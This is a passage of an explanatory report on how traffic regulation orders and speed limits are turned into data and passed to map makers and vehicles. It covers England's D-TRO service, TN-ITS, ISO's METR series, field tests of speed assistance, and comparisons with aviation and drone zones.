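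Two councils can also describe the same kind of place differently. The Department for Transport's *TRO-Modelling Key Concepts* says that the department prefers polygons, which outline an area, but also accepts a line along the road for a speed limit. The department accepts lines to make it easier for councils to join. Developers have to support both methods and match each to their own maps.

The service moves most points in the open data by a random distance of between 0.5 and 0.75 metres to protect Ordnance Survey's copyright in its maps. Temporary orders and places marked by a single point are exempt, and holders of an Ordnance Survey licence can get the original coordinates. The shift could matter at the edge of a loading bay, but it hardly matters for a speed limit, since a car at 30 mph covers 0.75 metres in about a twentieth of a second.

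Some rules depend on facts outside the order. A parking ban may apply on match days or during school terms, and the record can point to a website with the dates. If the school moves its half-term, the hours of the ban change but the record may not. Similarly, a record may show only that the national speed limit applies, so the user must work out the class of road and look up the number. If Parliament lowered that number, the limit on the road would change without any change to the record.

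Old orders present most of these difficulties at once. The department accepts that their content is sometimes "somewhat incompatible" with its more regular format. Councils can't upload scans of the orders or the maps attached to them, so someone has to interpret each order. Councils have also used different words for the same restriction over the years, and the department is still working on common definitions. If nobody knows when an old rule started, the department's instructions are to enter the current time. A limit from the 1990s could then appear to begin in 2026, which would mislead anyone using the record to find out what the law was in 2025.

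### How far adoption has got

The service began a private beta, a trial for invited users, in October 2024. Highways News' *Traffic Regulation Orders join the Digital Revolution* reported that more than 30 organisations took part. Because these included mapping and navigation companies, fewer than that number were councils, out of roughly 160 highway authorities. Huseyin (2025), in *Digital TRO project enters 'beta phase'*, reported the opening of the public beta on 10 October 2025. That December, a notice in TransportXtra's *Transforming TROs* (2025) was still inviting local authorities to digitise their orders.

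The department describes the amount of data in the service as "large" but gives no total. Any registered user could count the rows in the full download, but the count would not show how complete the collection is, because there is no reliable figure for the number of orders in force. A more useful measure would be the share of roads in each council's area whose speed limits are recorded in the service.

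Councils will probably not have to convert their existing orders. The Local Council Roads Innovation Group's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders D-TRO webinar 2* described the coming duty as publishing *new* orders, and AppyWay tells councils the same. However, section 93 would let ministers require more.

Some old orders will be converted anyway, because the validation rules require an amended or revoked provision to link to an existing record. A council amending an order from 1998 may have no such record, so it will presumably have to digitise the old order first or enter the changed version as new. Streets whose orders change often will enter the service this way, but others may take many years. Until then, a missing record doesn't mean that a road has no restrictions, so a vehicle needs a separate statement of which areas the data cover completely.

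Cost may slow progress further, even with the £37,000 grants. The Department for Transport's *Reform of traffic regulation orders impact assessment* (2022) valued the department's wider reform of traffic orders at £15.4 million for society as a whole and £23.3 million for business. If those figures are right, everyone else loses about £7.9 million in total, and councils are the most likely to bear that cost.

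### Two other formats

DATEX II is a family of European standards for exchanging traffic information, mostly between traffic control centres, road authorities and the services that inform drivers. The 2025 edition of Part 11 covers traffic regulations that software can interpret. Like the English model, it describes an order, the rules in it, and where and under what conditions they apply. The two are similar partly because the department adapted the English model's treatment of times and vehicle types from an earlier part of DATEX II.

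The main difference is scope. Part 11 has to work for many legal systems, while the English model has codes for restrictions specific to Britain, such as the yellow zigzag lines outside schools. A carmaker selling in both markets will need software to translate between them. Translating speed limits and turn bans should be fairly mechanical, but translating detailed kerb rules will probably lose some information.

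The Mobility Data Specification comes from American cities' dealings with scooter companies. Los Angeles started it in 2018, and the non-profit Open Mobility Foundation now maintains it. With its Policy format, a city can publish a file containing a rule such as "no more than 500 scooters downtown" or "8 mph on the promenade", along with the area, vehicle types and hours it applies to. Operators' software fetches the file and applies the rule to the fleet.

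The specification handles changes more neatly than England does. A city changes a policy by publishing a new one, not by editing the old one. The new policy has its own start date and lists the policies it replaces, so an operator can keep applying the old rule until the new one begins. The specification also requires at least 20 minutes between publication and start, to give operators time to fetch the change. That is enough for a scooter whose speed the operator controls remotely, but it would be far too short for a vehicle with a 14-day installation process.

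### Whether the order or the data should prevail

In England, the order prevails over the D-TRO. Causeway, another supplier of traffic order software, explains that the signed or sealed document held by the authority stays the definitive reference.

The best argument for giving legal force to the order rather than the data file is that the public has had a chance to object to a permanent order but not to the file. If the file had legal force, an official who typed 50 instead of 30 would raise the speed limit without a proposal or a notice, and drivers obeying the 30 signs would be following the wrong limit. The service is also a poor legal archive at present. The department doesn't plan to keep every old record, and one of its sample rules would delete inactive orders after three years. A driver challenging an old conviction would need a more permanent record, and settling a dispute over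 exactly where a parking bay ends would require coordinates that hadn't been randomly shifted.

The case for giving the data legal force is that a vehicle can act only on data. A developer that follows the official record exactly may still break the law because of an error in a document its software never reads. It could employ people to compare records with orders, but that would bring back the manual work the service was meant to end. Legal force would also make councils check the data more carefully, as Sweden's arrangement does for electronic publication. Where an order's wording is ambiguous, everyone using the coordinates would at least reach the same answer.

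Data can safely come first for scooter rules because a city can make compliance with its published policies a condition of an operator's permit, and the few companies concerned all have software that reads those policies. The same is not true of a traffic order, which binds every driver who passes, because nearly all drivers rely on signs.

Developers can guard against some disagreements between sources by having the vehicle follow the stricter one. If the record gives a speed limit of 40 and the camera reads 30, driving at 30 is lawful under either. But if two sources give opposite directions for a one-way street, neither is stricter, and the vehicle has to avoid the street until someone finds out which is right.

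A better long-term solution is to produce the order and the data from the same file. AppyWay describes map-based orders, in which the written document refers to a map and an amendment changes the map. If the council makes that map part of the legal order and exports the D-TRO from it, nobody has to type the location twice. The export could still contain a wrong code, but the order and the data would be far less likely to differ.

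There is a reasonable case for eventually giving the data legal force when orders are made this way, provided that the service keeps exact coordinates and a permanent archive. Where someone has interpreted an old written order and entered the result by hand, the written order should continue to prevail. Developers would then need a quick way to get errors in the data corrected, and the law would have to specify who pays if a vehicle causes harm by relying on an incorrect official record.

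## Passing road changes to map makers and vehicles

A car that stores speed limits usually gets them from a commercial map maker. Map makers find many changes by driving the roads or analysing data from vehicles. Both methods tend to detect a new limit only once its signs are in place, while the road authority knows about it earlier because it makes the change.

TN-ITS is the European specification and network through which road authorities send road changes to map makers. EU-funded projects developed the idea from 2004, and ERTICO, a partnership of public authorities and transport companies, has coordinated the network since 2013. The European Committee for Standardization published the specification as CEN/TS 17268 in December 2018.

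### What an update contains

A change passes through five steps:

1. An official enters the new limit in the authority's road database.
2. Software exports only the entries that have changed since the last exchange.
3. The authority publishes the export through a web service, which map makers can find on the country's national access point.
4. The map maker fetches the export, checks it against other sources, finds the place on its own map and changes the limit there.
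5. The vehicle receives the new map. Depending on the car, this may be a complete map, an update for one area, or data that a server sends during the drive.

If the council in the earlier example published its change to Mill Road this way, a simplified update would contain the following:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code for this speed limit in the authority's database |
| Type of feature | Speed limit |
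| Value | 30 mph |
| Conditions and dates | All vehicles, from 1 July 2026 |
| Location | Mill Road, from Station Road to the river bridge |
| Type of change | Modification of an existing limit |

The map maker uses the identifier to find which stored limit to replace. If it never received the entry for the old limit of 40, it has nothing to modify, so the format also allows an authority to send its full data set.

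Sending only the changes keeps the files small, but a missed file leaves an error in the map. CEN/TS 17268 makes the map maker responsible for keeping track of when it last fetched the data successfully. Savva's *Road network attributes changes* lists two files for the Cypriot feed, one with the changes recorded the day before and one with all changes since 1 January 2019. If a map maker's software breaks down on Wednesday and misses Tuesday's changes, Thursday's daily file won't include them, but the longer file will.

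The Cypriot feed covers the trans-European network of major routes, so it won't help a car on a residential street. Its stated update interval of up to 24 hours also starts only when an official records the change. If the official records a new limit three weeks after the signs go up, the daily file will be three weeks late.

TN-ITS updates can't change the shape of the road network. An authority can use one to report a new weight limit on a bridge, but a map maker has to learn about a new bypass another way. The specification also excludes fast-changing information such as the speed limits on electronic motorway signs, which authorities usually send in DATEX II.

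### Matching a location between two maps

Two maps of the same town rarely match exactly. The authority's map may divide Mill Road into three segments, while the map maker's divides it into five, numbers them differently, and places them a few metres further north. A segment number from one map therefore can't be used to find the same stretch of road on the other.

CEN/TS 17268 supports several ways to avoid this problem. OpenLR and AGORA-C describe a place by features that all good maps should share. Linear referencing gives a distance along a road in the authority's own database.

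With OpenLR, the authority's software describes a stretch of road by a few points along it. Each point has coordinates, the road's compass direction, class and physical type, and the distance to the next point. The map maker's software searches its own map for roads near each point and scores how well they fit. It then works out the shortest route between the best candidates and compares its length with the distance the authority gave.

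For Mill Road, the first point would have a direction of about 74 degrees and a distance of 782 metres to the bridge. Suppose the nearest road on the map maker's map is a service lane 4 metres away that runs at 160 degrees, and the next nearest is 6 metres away and runs at 75 degrees. The software should choose the second road because its direction is much closer, although the road is further away. If the route from there to the bridge measures 790 metres, it is only about 1% longer than the stated distance, so the match is probably right.

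A match can fail if the map maker's copy lacks a new roundabout or gives the road a different class. Someone then has to look up the place in the authority's database, and the linear reference makes this easier. A wrong match does more harm than a failed one because the software reports no problem. If the map maker's segment is correctly matched but continues past the bridge, the software has to split it there, or the limit of 30 will extend too far.

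### What the deployments achieved

TN-ITS GO, an EU-funded project that ran from 2018 to 2021, set up the service in 14 member states. TN-ITS reported in ERTICO's *Reflection paper on the future of a common European mobility data space* that countries could deploy it quickly. In a 2023 presentation, *TN-ITS Road Data Exchange*, Kleine counted six of the 14 deployments as operational and eight as pilots. Kleine was president of TN-ITS and worked for the map maker HERE.

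The same presentation listed operational feeds that year in Sweden, Finland, Flanders, the Netherlands and Hungary. Nine countries had pilots, including Cyprus, France, Spain, Ireland and the United Kingdom. The British pilot combined Ordnance Survey's road network with local authorities' speed limits, according to ERTICO's *European standard for map updates unifies UK's digital infrastructure data*, and its organisers planned to add traffic regulation orders later.

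Kleine described the feeds as having "up to daily freshness", meaning they can publish as often as once a day. No deployment appears to have published measurements of how long a change on the road takes to reach a vehicle. There are also no public figures for what share of locations map makers match successfully, or how often the authorities' data are wrong. The project therefore showed that many countries can produce a feed, but not how much sooner drivers get the right limit.

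A daily feed would probably save less time than one might expect, because the map maker still has to check each change and the vehicles still have to install it. As with D-TROs, having the council start early would save more time than making the feed faster.

Road authorities had two overlapping data formats to choose from, TN-ITS and DATEX II. ERTICO reports that Part 14 of DATEX II now includes the concepts behind TN-ITS. TISGRADE, an EU project running from November 2025 to December 2028 in 20 member states and Norway, is working on the quality of the data, including speed limits. ERTICO acknowledges that many rules still exist only in spreadsheets, PDF files and local archives.

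In *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems*, van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard (2025) explain that EU law requires companies providing traffic information to use the authorities' speed limits once the data reach a minimum quality. The law left that minimum to be worked out. The industry association TISA proposed a scale for it in its *RTTI 5-Star Rating Specification* (2025). Until authorities and companies agree on a threshold, a map maker can reasonably argue that it isn't yet obliged to use a poor feed.

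### Speed limits inside the car

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) shows the driver the speed limit and either warns them when they exceed it or reduces the car's power. EU law has required it in all new cars since July 2024. The driver can override it and remains responsible for the car's speed, so it is not an automated driving system. But it gets the speed limit from the same two sources, a camera and a stored map, and testers have measured how often that limit is wrong.

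The camera reads signs as the car approaches them. It can pick up a temporary limit at roadworks that no map contains, but it can't detect a limit that has no sign. Kleine's presentation estimates, from HERE's own data, that more than 60% of speed limits have no sign of their own and follow from general rules, such as the limit for built-up areas. It also cites a 2021 figure from the carmakers' association ACEA that puts the average performance of camera-only systems at about 50%. HERE sells maps, so it has an interest in these numbers, but a car that turns out of a driveway onto an unsigned street does need a map to know the limit.

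The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements. The system must recognise a numerical speed limit sign no later than two seconds after the car passes it. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. In a road test, the system must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways or similar roads. When it can't determine the limit, it may show an assumed one, but only with a question mark beside it.

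The regulation also requires that, for 14 years after building a car, the manufacturer keep the system as reliable as the road test demands. If the system uses a map, the manufacturer must offer updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years and for a reasonable fee after that. The car's map version must also be easy to check.

A yearly update is a low minimum. Kleine estimates that 5 to 10% of speed limits change each year, so a map that was perfect at release would have 5 to 10% of its limits wrong a year later. The road test allows errors on 10% of the distance, and an old map alone could use up most of that allowance. The camera will correct many of these errors, but it is least useful where there are no signs.

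Stored limits could be much more out of date in older cars. Suppose an owner stops updating when the free period ends and drives the car for another seven years. If the same share of limits changes each year, spread at random over the roads, between 30% and 52% of the stored limits will have changed by the end. The real figure is probably lower, because some roads change repeatedly and others never do. The regulation requires the manufacturer to offer updates, but the owner doesn't have to buy or install them. Automatic updates over a mobile connection, which the regulation permits but doesn't require, avoid part of this problem.

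### Field tests found many errors where the limit changes

In June 2026, the British vehicle safety organisation Thatcham Research published tests of ISA in three cars. Its team drove them about 4,500 miles over more than three weeks, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. The testers calculated accuracy by distance, as the EU does, and also counted how often the cars showed the correct limit where the limit changed.

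| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The two measures can differ this much because most errors don't last long. If the limit changes 100 times on a 100-mile drive and the car gets 20 of the changes wrong, each for a tenth of a mile, it shows the wrong limit for only two miles. It scores 98% by distance and 80% by changes.

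The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW made fewer but larger errors. Awan (2026) reported in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that all three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist on British roads, such as 15 and 100 mph. If adaptive cruise control follows such a reading, the car may brake or accelerate sharply.

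Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that delays of up to two seconds did not count as errors, so slow recognition within the legal allowance doesn't explain the results. Thatcham told Autocar that the three systems represent 10% of those in new cars, so the others may do better or worse.

These results don't show how many errors came from outdated maps. A wrong limit could also come from a misread sign or from a map that was never right. Thatcham's engineers found that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was weaker, and with illuminated signs, which is a camera problem. To measure outdated data separately, a tester would have to compare the car's stored limits with the dates when the authorities changed them.

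Earlier public testing gives little help. Until 2025, Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, used a route of only 100 km, often with one country's signs and markings. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* says that since 2026 its drivers have driven each model more than 2,000 km across at least three countries. That should produce enough readings to compare countries that have good official feeds with those that don't, if Euro NCAP publishes the results in enough detail.

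### When the camera and the map disagree

The EU regulation doesn't give general priority to either the map or the camera, but it limits how far a manufacturer can favour the map. The system has to recognise numerical signs promptly, and the tests are meant to cover temporary signs at roadworks, so a car that ignored the camera whenever the map disagreed would fail the tests.

When a vehicle's camera clearly reads a sign with a number on it, the vehicle should normally use that reading instead of the map. The sign is there now, while the map may be a year old, and the drivers around the car are following the sign. *Digital twin use cases* (Soni, Reshad and Kotilainen, 2025), a study for European road authorities, concluded that physical signs would remain essential for the foreseeable future, partly because detailed maps for automated driving don't cover every road.

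But the software needs to check the reading before acting on it. A car in Britain that reads 100 mph should reject the number, since no road there has that limit. The camera may also read a plausible number from another road's sign, such as a 30 sign on the exit beside a 70 mph motorway. Following the stricter source would then make the car brake hard in fast traffic, though that rule is usually safe when a vehicle's data conflict. The map can prevent this by showing that the sign stands on the exit.

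Where the camera finds no sign, the map must supply the speed limit. The software should rely on that value less if the map is old or a recent sign indicated a different one. An automated driving system needs to be stricter than ISA because it has no driver to notice a wrong limit. If the map's limit and the sign's are both plausible for the road, the system should slow gradually to the lower one and send a discrepancy report.

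Readings from many cars are better evidence than a reading from one. If 20 out of 25 cars read a speed limit of 30 where the map has 40, the map is probably wrong, but a single reading of 30 may come from a camera that misread a sticker on a lorry. Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping*, studied fleets of 5 to 50 vehicles because the effect of fleet size on map quality was still poorly understood. Collecting 25 readings on a quiet lane may take weeks, so official data should help most on the roads with the least traffic.

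### How maps followed new default limits in Wales and Ireland

A change to a default limit is difficult for both sources. It alters the limit on thousands of roads on one day, and many of them have no sign for a camera to read.

On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default limit on restricted roads, mostly lit residential streets, from 30 to 20 mph. The BBC's *20mph* put the length of road affected at 7,700 of the country's roughly 22,000 miles. Streets with the new default needed 20 mph signs only at points where the limit changed, so a car starting in the middle of a village could drive some way without passing one.

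The navigation company Garmin told the BBC that it updated its street maps up to twice a year. If Wales's change just missed a release, even a driver who installed every update could have waited about six months for the next one. Google said only that it monitored changes regularly. The RAC, a motoring organisation, advised drivers to follow the signs until the companies had updated their maps.

Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, relied on volunteers to update its map when Wales changed its 30 mph speed limits to 20 mph. They planned the work in *Wales change from 30mph to 20mph speed limits*, a discussion Martin started on Waze's forum. They couldn't replace every 30 with 20, because councils had kept the higher limit on some roads. About two months before the change, the national map of these exceptions had no data for three councils, one of which later emailed a list to a volunteer.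 The Welsh Government's *Exception roads by Order 20mph by Order roads* describes its map as illustrative and leaves out part-time 20 mph limits.

The volunteers started editing on Friday 15 September, two days before the new limit. One of them expected Waze to copy the map at 6 am on Saturday, process it for 16 hours and put it into the app early on Sunday, so the gap may have been only a few hours for streets edited on Friday. Edits made after the Saturday copy would have had to wait for the next one. One volunteer shared a page listing the residential streets still set to 30, but nobody seems to have published how many remained that Sunday.

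Cars with built-in maps could take far longer. In May 2025, about 20 months after the change, Nation.Cymru's *Drivers ‘risk fines’ as old sat navs miss Wales’ 20mph zones* (2025) reported a warning from the price comparison site MoneySuperMarket that many factory-fitted systems didn't update automatically. For some, the owner had to take out a memory card and load new data onto it from a computer. MoneySuperMarket had not measured how many cars were affected. It pointed to a rise in speeding offences in north Wales from 62,742 in 2023 to 97,088 in 2024, but a lower limit would increase offences even if every map were correct.

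Ireland lowered its default limit on rural local roads from 80 to 60 km/h on 7 February 2025. In *New speed limits in Ireland*, another discussion on Waze's forum, a user asked when the app would follow. The first reply said that volunteers would have to make the changes by hand, which would take "quite some time". According to a later reply, Waze's head office had changed the limit on all these roads in one update. The replies have no visible dates, so it is unknown how long the update took to arrive. The bulk change spared the volunteers a great deal of work, and it was possible because the new limit depended on the class of road, which the map already recorded. Any local road with its own limit would still have needed checking.

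The Irish change also affected cars that read signs correctly. The Irish government's *Speed limits on rural and local roads change from 80km/h to 60km/h* explains that some roads have a "rural speed limit sign" instead of a number. The sign stayed the same, but the limit it stood for fell from 80 km/h to 60 km/h. A car whose camera recognised the sign would still display 80 if its software used the old meaning. Updating the limits on the map might not correct this, because the meaning of each sign may be stored separately, in which case the manufacturer would have to update that too.

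## Timing a change and marking when stored rules expire

A vehicle can't determine from a stored speed limit alone whether that limit is still the law, so the stored copy needs an expiry date, after which the vehicle should no longer rely on it. This date is separate from any end date in the rule. For example, the speed limit on Mill Road might have no end date, but a copy that a car downloaded in May could be wrong by July if the council has changed the limit.

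METR, the ISO series on distributing trustworthy traffic rules, has the most detailed design for timing rule changes and marking when stored rules expire. ISO calls the time a stored copy of the rules counts as accurate its "freshness period" and gives one week as an example. Much of the detail is openly available only in draft pages that ISO/TC 204 last modified in April 2022, and the published standard may differ on some points.

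### What a signature proves

In METR, a translator turns each legal rule into data, and an authorised organisation signs the data. A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from the data with a secret key. The vehicle checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the data. Soni and colleagues describe a signed speed limit that contains the exact location, the start and end times, and a certificate identifying the official and what that official may regulate. A vehicle could therefore reject a speed limit from an official who may only set parking rules.

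The distributor packages the signed rules for an area into sets and gives each set an expiry date before sending it to vehicles.

A valid signature doesn't show that a rule is still in force. If someone resends last year's file for Mill Road, with its limit of 40, the signature will pass the check because the file is genuine. Only the expiry date shows that the rule has lapsed, and the signature has to cover that date too, or anyone could extend it.

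The signature also can't show that the translator typed the right number. The ISO/TC 204 draft therefore includes an optional certifier, who compares the electronic rule with the legal one and leaves evidence of the check for users. The certifier may also find that the crew put a parking sign in a different place from the one in the order, perhaps because of a fire hydrant. Certification costs money, so the draft lets each jurisdiction decide where it is worthwhile, though certifying speed limits seems a better use of the money than certifying parking bays.

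### Expected and unexpected changes

The 2022 draft divides rules into expected and unexpected. An expected rule reaches every vehicle through the normal downloads before it takes effect. An unexpected rule takes effect while older copies are still fresh, so it has to be pushed over a live channel. ISO now calls the two kinds "pre-announced" and "emergent".

Any rule, even an ordinary permanent speed limit, becomes unexpected if the distributor releases it too late. Suppose copies stay fresh for one week and the limit on Mill Road falls to 30 at the start of 1 July. If the distributor releases the change at the start of 24 June, every copy that is still fresh on 1 July includes it. If the release slips to 26 June, a car that downloaded its rules just beforehand has a copy that is wrong from 1 July but fresh until 3 July.

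As long as vehicles never use expired copies, the longest possible gap is:

longest gap = freshness period − notice given in the data

If the notice is at least as long as the freshness period, there is no gap. Here the notice is five days and the freshness period is seven, so the gap can be up to two days.

Some rules have no exact start time that anyone could send in advance. A new stop sign normally takes effect when a crew installs it, and the crew may be early or late. Under the draft, vehicles can download the stop sign as an inactive rule, which the crew activates with a short message from the site. The draft also lets the crew broadcast a temporary rule until vehicles receive the new one through their normal downloads.

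The temporary rule has to overlap with the permanent one. If the crew installs the sign on 1 July and the distributor adds it to the normal set on 3 July, the last copy without it expires on 10 July, so the crew must keep broadcasting until then. For that week, some vehicles will receive the same stop sign twice, and the draft warns designers to make sure this causes no trouble. A vehicle that stopped twice at one junction could surprise the driver behind.

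A vehicle can have an up-to-date copy of a conditional rule and still not know whether the rule is active. The ISO/TC 204 draft gives the example of a rule that applies from midnight to 6 am when there is snow. The data must specify whether midnight means local time, and whether the vehicle or the distributor decides if there is snow. Otherwise, two cars on the same road could follow different rules.

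### The six states of coverage

A vehicle also needs to know how complete its rules are, which England's D-TRO records don't show. Under the draft, the distributor would report one of six states for each type of rule in each area. For weight limits, they would work like this:

| State | What it means for weight limits | What an automated lorry can do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The data include every weight limit in the area | Plan its route from the data |
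| Unavailable or incomplete | Electronic limits exist, but some are missing or have expired | Use what there is and look for signs |
| Exceptions missing | The limits are there, but not all the exemptions | Obey every limit, even where an exemption might apply |
| Not electronic | Limits exist only on paper and on signs | Rely on signs or avoid the area |
| None exists | There are no limits, and every authority has agreed to report any new one | Treat the roads as unrestricted |
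| None known | At least one authority does not take part, so there may be limits | Rely on signs or avoid the area |

The draft lists the states but leaves the response to the vehicle's developer, so the last column is only a sensible reading of them.

A search for weight limits returns an empty list both when no limits exist and when none are known, so the two cases are easy to confuse. For example, an 18-tonne automated lorry might have a choice of routes through two villages. In the first, the county and the parish have both confirmed that there are no weight limits. In the second, the county has never joined the system, and an old bridge has a 7.5-tonne limit that appears only on a sign. Software that treats an empty list as "no limits" will consider both routes open. If it picks the second, the lorry's camera may not detect the sign until the lorry reaches the bridge, on a lane too narrow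 to turn round in.

"None exists" also means that the authorities have agreed to report any limit they create, so the lorry can rely on the empty list until its copy expires. With "none known", the lorry could not rely on an empty list even if it downloaded the list again every hour.

The same distinction decides whether a vehicle may use a default speed limit. The draft describes a hypothetical car whose operational design domain requires electronic speed limits. The car can still drive on a road with no entry in the data if it knows the default for that class of road and the area's authorities have confirmed that no local limit exists. Without that confirmation, the default would be a guess. Where the jurisdiction allows variable and unexpected limits, the car also needs a live source for them.

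### When the sign and the data disagree

Under METR, each electronic rule would include its rank relative to signs and other electronic rules. A car needs this even when all its information is correct, because several rules can apply to the same road. The draft gives an example with five speed limits: the default for the road's class, the highest limit that a local authority may set, the normal limit on the signs, a lower one for rain or darkness, and a temporary one for roadworks. The data also have to show whether the electronic rule is legally binding, merely supplements the signs, or is only for testing.

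Rank determines which rule applies if the car has read both correctly, but the car may have misread one. In another example from ISO/TC 204, the data give a speed limit of 80 and the camera reads 30. If the camera's reading has a high confidence score, the software may follow the sign. If the score is low, the software may treat the 3 as a misread 8 and keep to 80. The limit on the previous stretch of road can help it decide. A developer should keep the question of which rule ranks higher separate from the question of whether the car read it correctly, because a legal rule that signs always take priority would be dangerous if the software applied it to misread signs.

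Whatever the vehicle decides, it should send a discrepancy report, storing the report until it has a connection. A handler removes the sender's identity and passes the report to a verifier, who decides whether to send someone to look or only count the reports. The translator investigates credible cases and either corrects the data or asks for a new sign. Meanwhile, the distributor can tell vehicles about a confirmed discrepancy and which source to follow.

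Part 3 of the series adds a check on the vehicles. According to ISO, METR can alert a manufacturer if its cars keep reporting discrepancies that don't exist. For this, the handler would presumably have to keep the make of the car when it removes the other details.

A correction may also have to apply retroactively. ISO describes an electronic parking ban that starts at 03:00 when the legal ban starts at 08:00. A van that parked there at 05:00 broke no law. METR calls the incorrect electronic rule "revoked", meaning it was never enforceable, whereas a "rescinded" rule was valid until it ended. England's D-TRO format uses "revoke" for ending a valid rule, so software that handles both formats must translate the term as well as the data.

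### When the connection fails

The draft calls for giving vehicles advance information about where coverage is poor, so that they can download the rules for those places before they arrive. It notes that governments sometimes shut down communications for national security, another reason to keep an up-to-date copy of the rules. Vehicles in a dead zone would receive unexpected rules through short-range broadcasts from the site, so a crew closing a lane in a valley without phone reception would need its own transmitter.

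Silence on a live channel could mean that there are no new rules or that the transmitter has lost power. For traffic lights, the draft addresses this by listing in the normal download which junctions should be broadcasting. A vehicle that reaches one of these junctions and receives nothing can tell that something has failed. It must then read the lights with its camera or stop somewhere safe.

This is harder for emergency vehicles, since nobody can list where they will be. In one of the draft's examples, the distributor has promised that emergency vehicles will broadcast their presence, but one does not. The automated car keeps driving as normal, and the human driver may have to notice the emergency vehicle and give way. A robotaxi has no human driver, so its developer can't let a promised broadcast replace cameras and microphones.

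The ISO/TC 204 draft makes the distributor responsible for announcing that the system is degraded, though an editor questions in a comment whether this is reasonable. A vehicle that has lost its own connection won't receive the announcement, so it has to detect the problem from the age of its stored rules and the time since it last heard from the distributor. If only one distributor has failed, the vehicle can look up another that covers the same area.

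The draft treats any use of an expired copy as being at the user's risk. But a car whose copy expired during a month in an underground garage should not need a tow truck every time. The draft suggests letting a person drive the car, updating it remotely, or having local law permit limited operation, for example with its hazard lights on. One editor also wondered whether a tow truck could carry the update.

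### How much of METR exists

In 2021, the committee hoped to finish by the end of 2024. ISO published Part 1, the vocabulary, in March 2025. Part 2, which explains how the system should operate, and Part 3, which covers its overall requirements and architecture, followed in October 2025. In June 2026, ISO still listed Part 4, which covers requirements for each component, as a draft in its approval phase. Soni and colleagues reported in 2025 that the committee expected at least two more years of work.

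Each country also has to adapt the series to its own law. Norway has started with NS 8210-1, the first part of a national series, which Standard Norway announces in *New Standard for Management of Electronic Traffic Regulations in the Norwegian Context*. The country's public roads administration leads the process. Soni and colleagues count Norway among the frontrunners, along with the United Kingdom for its D-TROs.

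No road authority appears to have published results from a pilot of the whole chain, from the signed rule to the vehicle and back through discrepancy reports. The nearest American work is a project by FHWA, the US federal highway agency, to connect a database of traffic laws to driving software in the CARLA driving simulator. A simulation can show whether software uses a rule correctly once it receives the rule, but not whether several thousand towns will keep their rules up to date. METR's design addresses that problem in detail, but only a real deployment can test the design.

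### Aviation changes its rules on common dates

Aviation has used a simpler approach for decades. Under AIRAC, a system run through the International Civil Aviation Organization, countries introduce planned changes to routes, airspace and procedures on common dates 28 days apart. The dates are always Thursdays, such as 11 June and 9 July 2026.

A country must send out the details at least 42 days before the effective date so that users have them at least 28 days before it. For major changes, the recommended notice is 56 days. After the effective date, the information must stay the same for at least another 28 days, unless it was temporary to begin with. A supplier can therefore build one navigation database for each cycle, and the crew can load the next one while the current one is still valid.

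Under this system, a country with no changes for a particular date is still supposed to send a notice to that effect. Users can then tell "nothing has changed" from "the update got lost", much as METR separates "none exists" from "none known".

The same timetable would close the gap on Mill Road but delay the rule. The council made its order on 1 June, and 42 days later is 13 July, so the first available date would be 6 August. The 55-day chain from the original example would finish on 26 July, in time for the switch. But the lower limit would start 36 days later than the council wanted, and during that time every driver, human or automated, could lawfully drive at 40. If the council acted because of crashes, the delay could easily do more harm than the gap would have.

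Fixed dates have another drawback for road rules. Pilots and their instruments get new rules from published data, but most drivers get them from signs, and no council has enough crews to replace a month's worth of signs in one night. Fixed dates would work better for changes that need few signs, such as a new national default speed limit.

Urgent and temporary changes in aviation go out as NOTAMs, short notices about things like a closed runway. Each has a start time and usually an end time. If the end time is only an estimate, the notice stays in force until someone cancels or replaces it, so software must not delete it when the estimated time passes. Notices about roadworks, which can overrun, would need the same handling.

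NOTAMs also show what happens when a channel for urgent notices fills up. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew landing at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and pulled up just in time. The notice that the runway next to theirs was closed was on page 8 of a 27-page briefing, and neither pilot had it in mind during the approach. Fatigue from reading isn't a problem for software, but it can misinterpret the abbreviated free text that makes up much of a NOTAM. A road system that sent every parking suspension through its emergency channel would have a similar problem, at least on a slow connection.

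### Drone zones and DJI's change of approach

EU countries can create geographical zones where drones are banned or need permission to fly. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947, they must publish these zones, and the period for which each is valid, in a common digital format. The format in general use, ED-269, has fields for the type of restriction, the height range, and the start and end times. It also has a value for "no restriction", so a country can explicitly mark an area as open.

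Where a country has set up U-space, the EU's system of traffic services for drones, the service provider must also include the time of the last update, along with a version number, a period of validity, or both. The operator can then see how old the information is, which it could not tell from the zone's own dates.

The drone manufacturer DJI used to keep its own map of restricted zones, and its software prevented drones from taking off in some of them. The map included some places where flying was legal, and a pilot with permission still had to ask DJI to unlock the drone.

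In January 2024, DJI began replacing its map with official data in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, starting with those whose maps met the technical standard, such as Belgium, Germany and France. It made a similar change in the United States in January 2025, using data from the Federal Aviation Administration. Most of the former no-fly zones there became warnings that the pilot can dismiss. DJI argued that this matched the regulators' principle that operators are responsible for following the rules.

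Using official data was clearly an improvement, since a manufacturer has no authority to decide where people may fly and always learns of changes after the body that makes them. Dropping the automatic block is more debatable. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, warned that it could greatly affect safety, especially among pilots who know little about airspace. Four days before the American announcement, a DJI drone had hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles despite a temporary flight restriction. It isn't clear that the old system would have prevented the collision.

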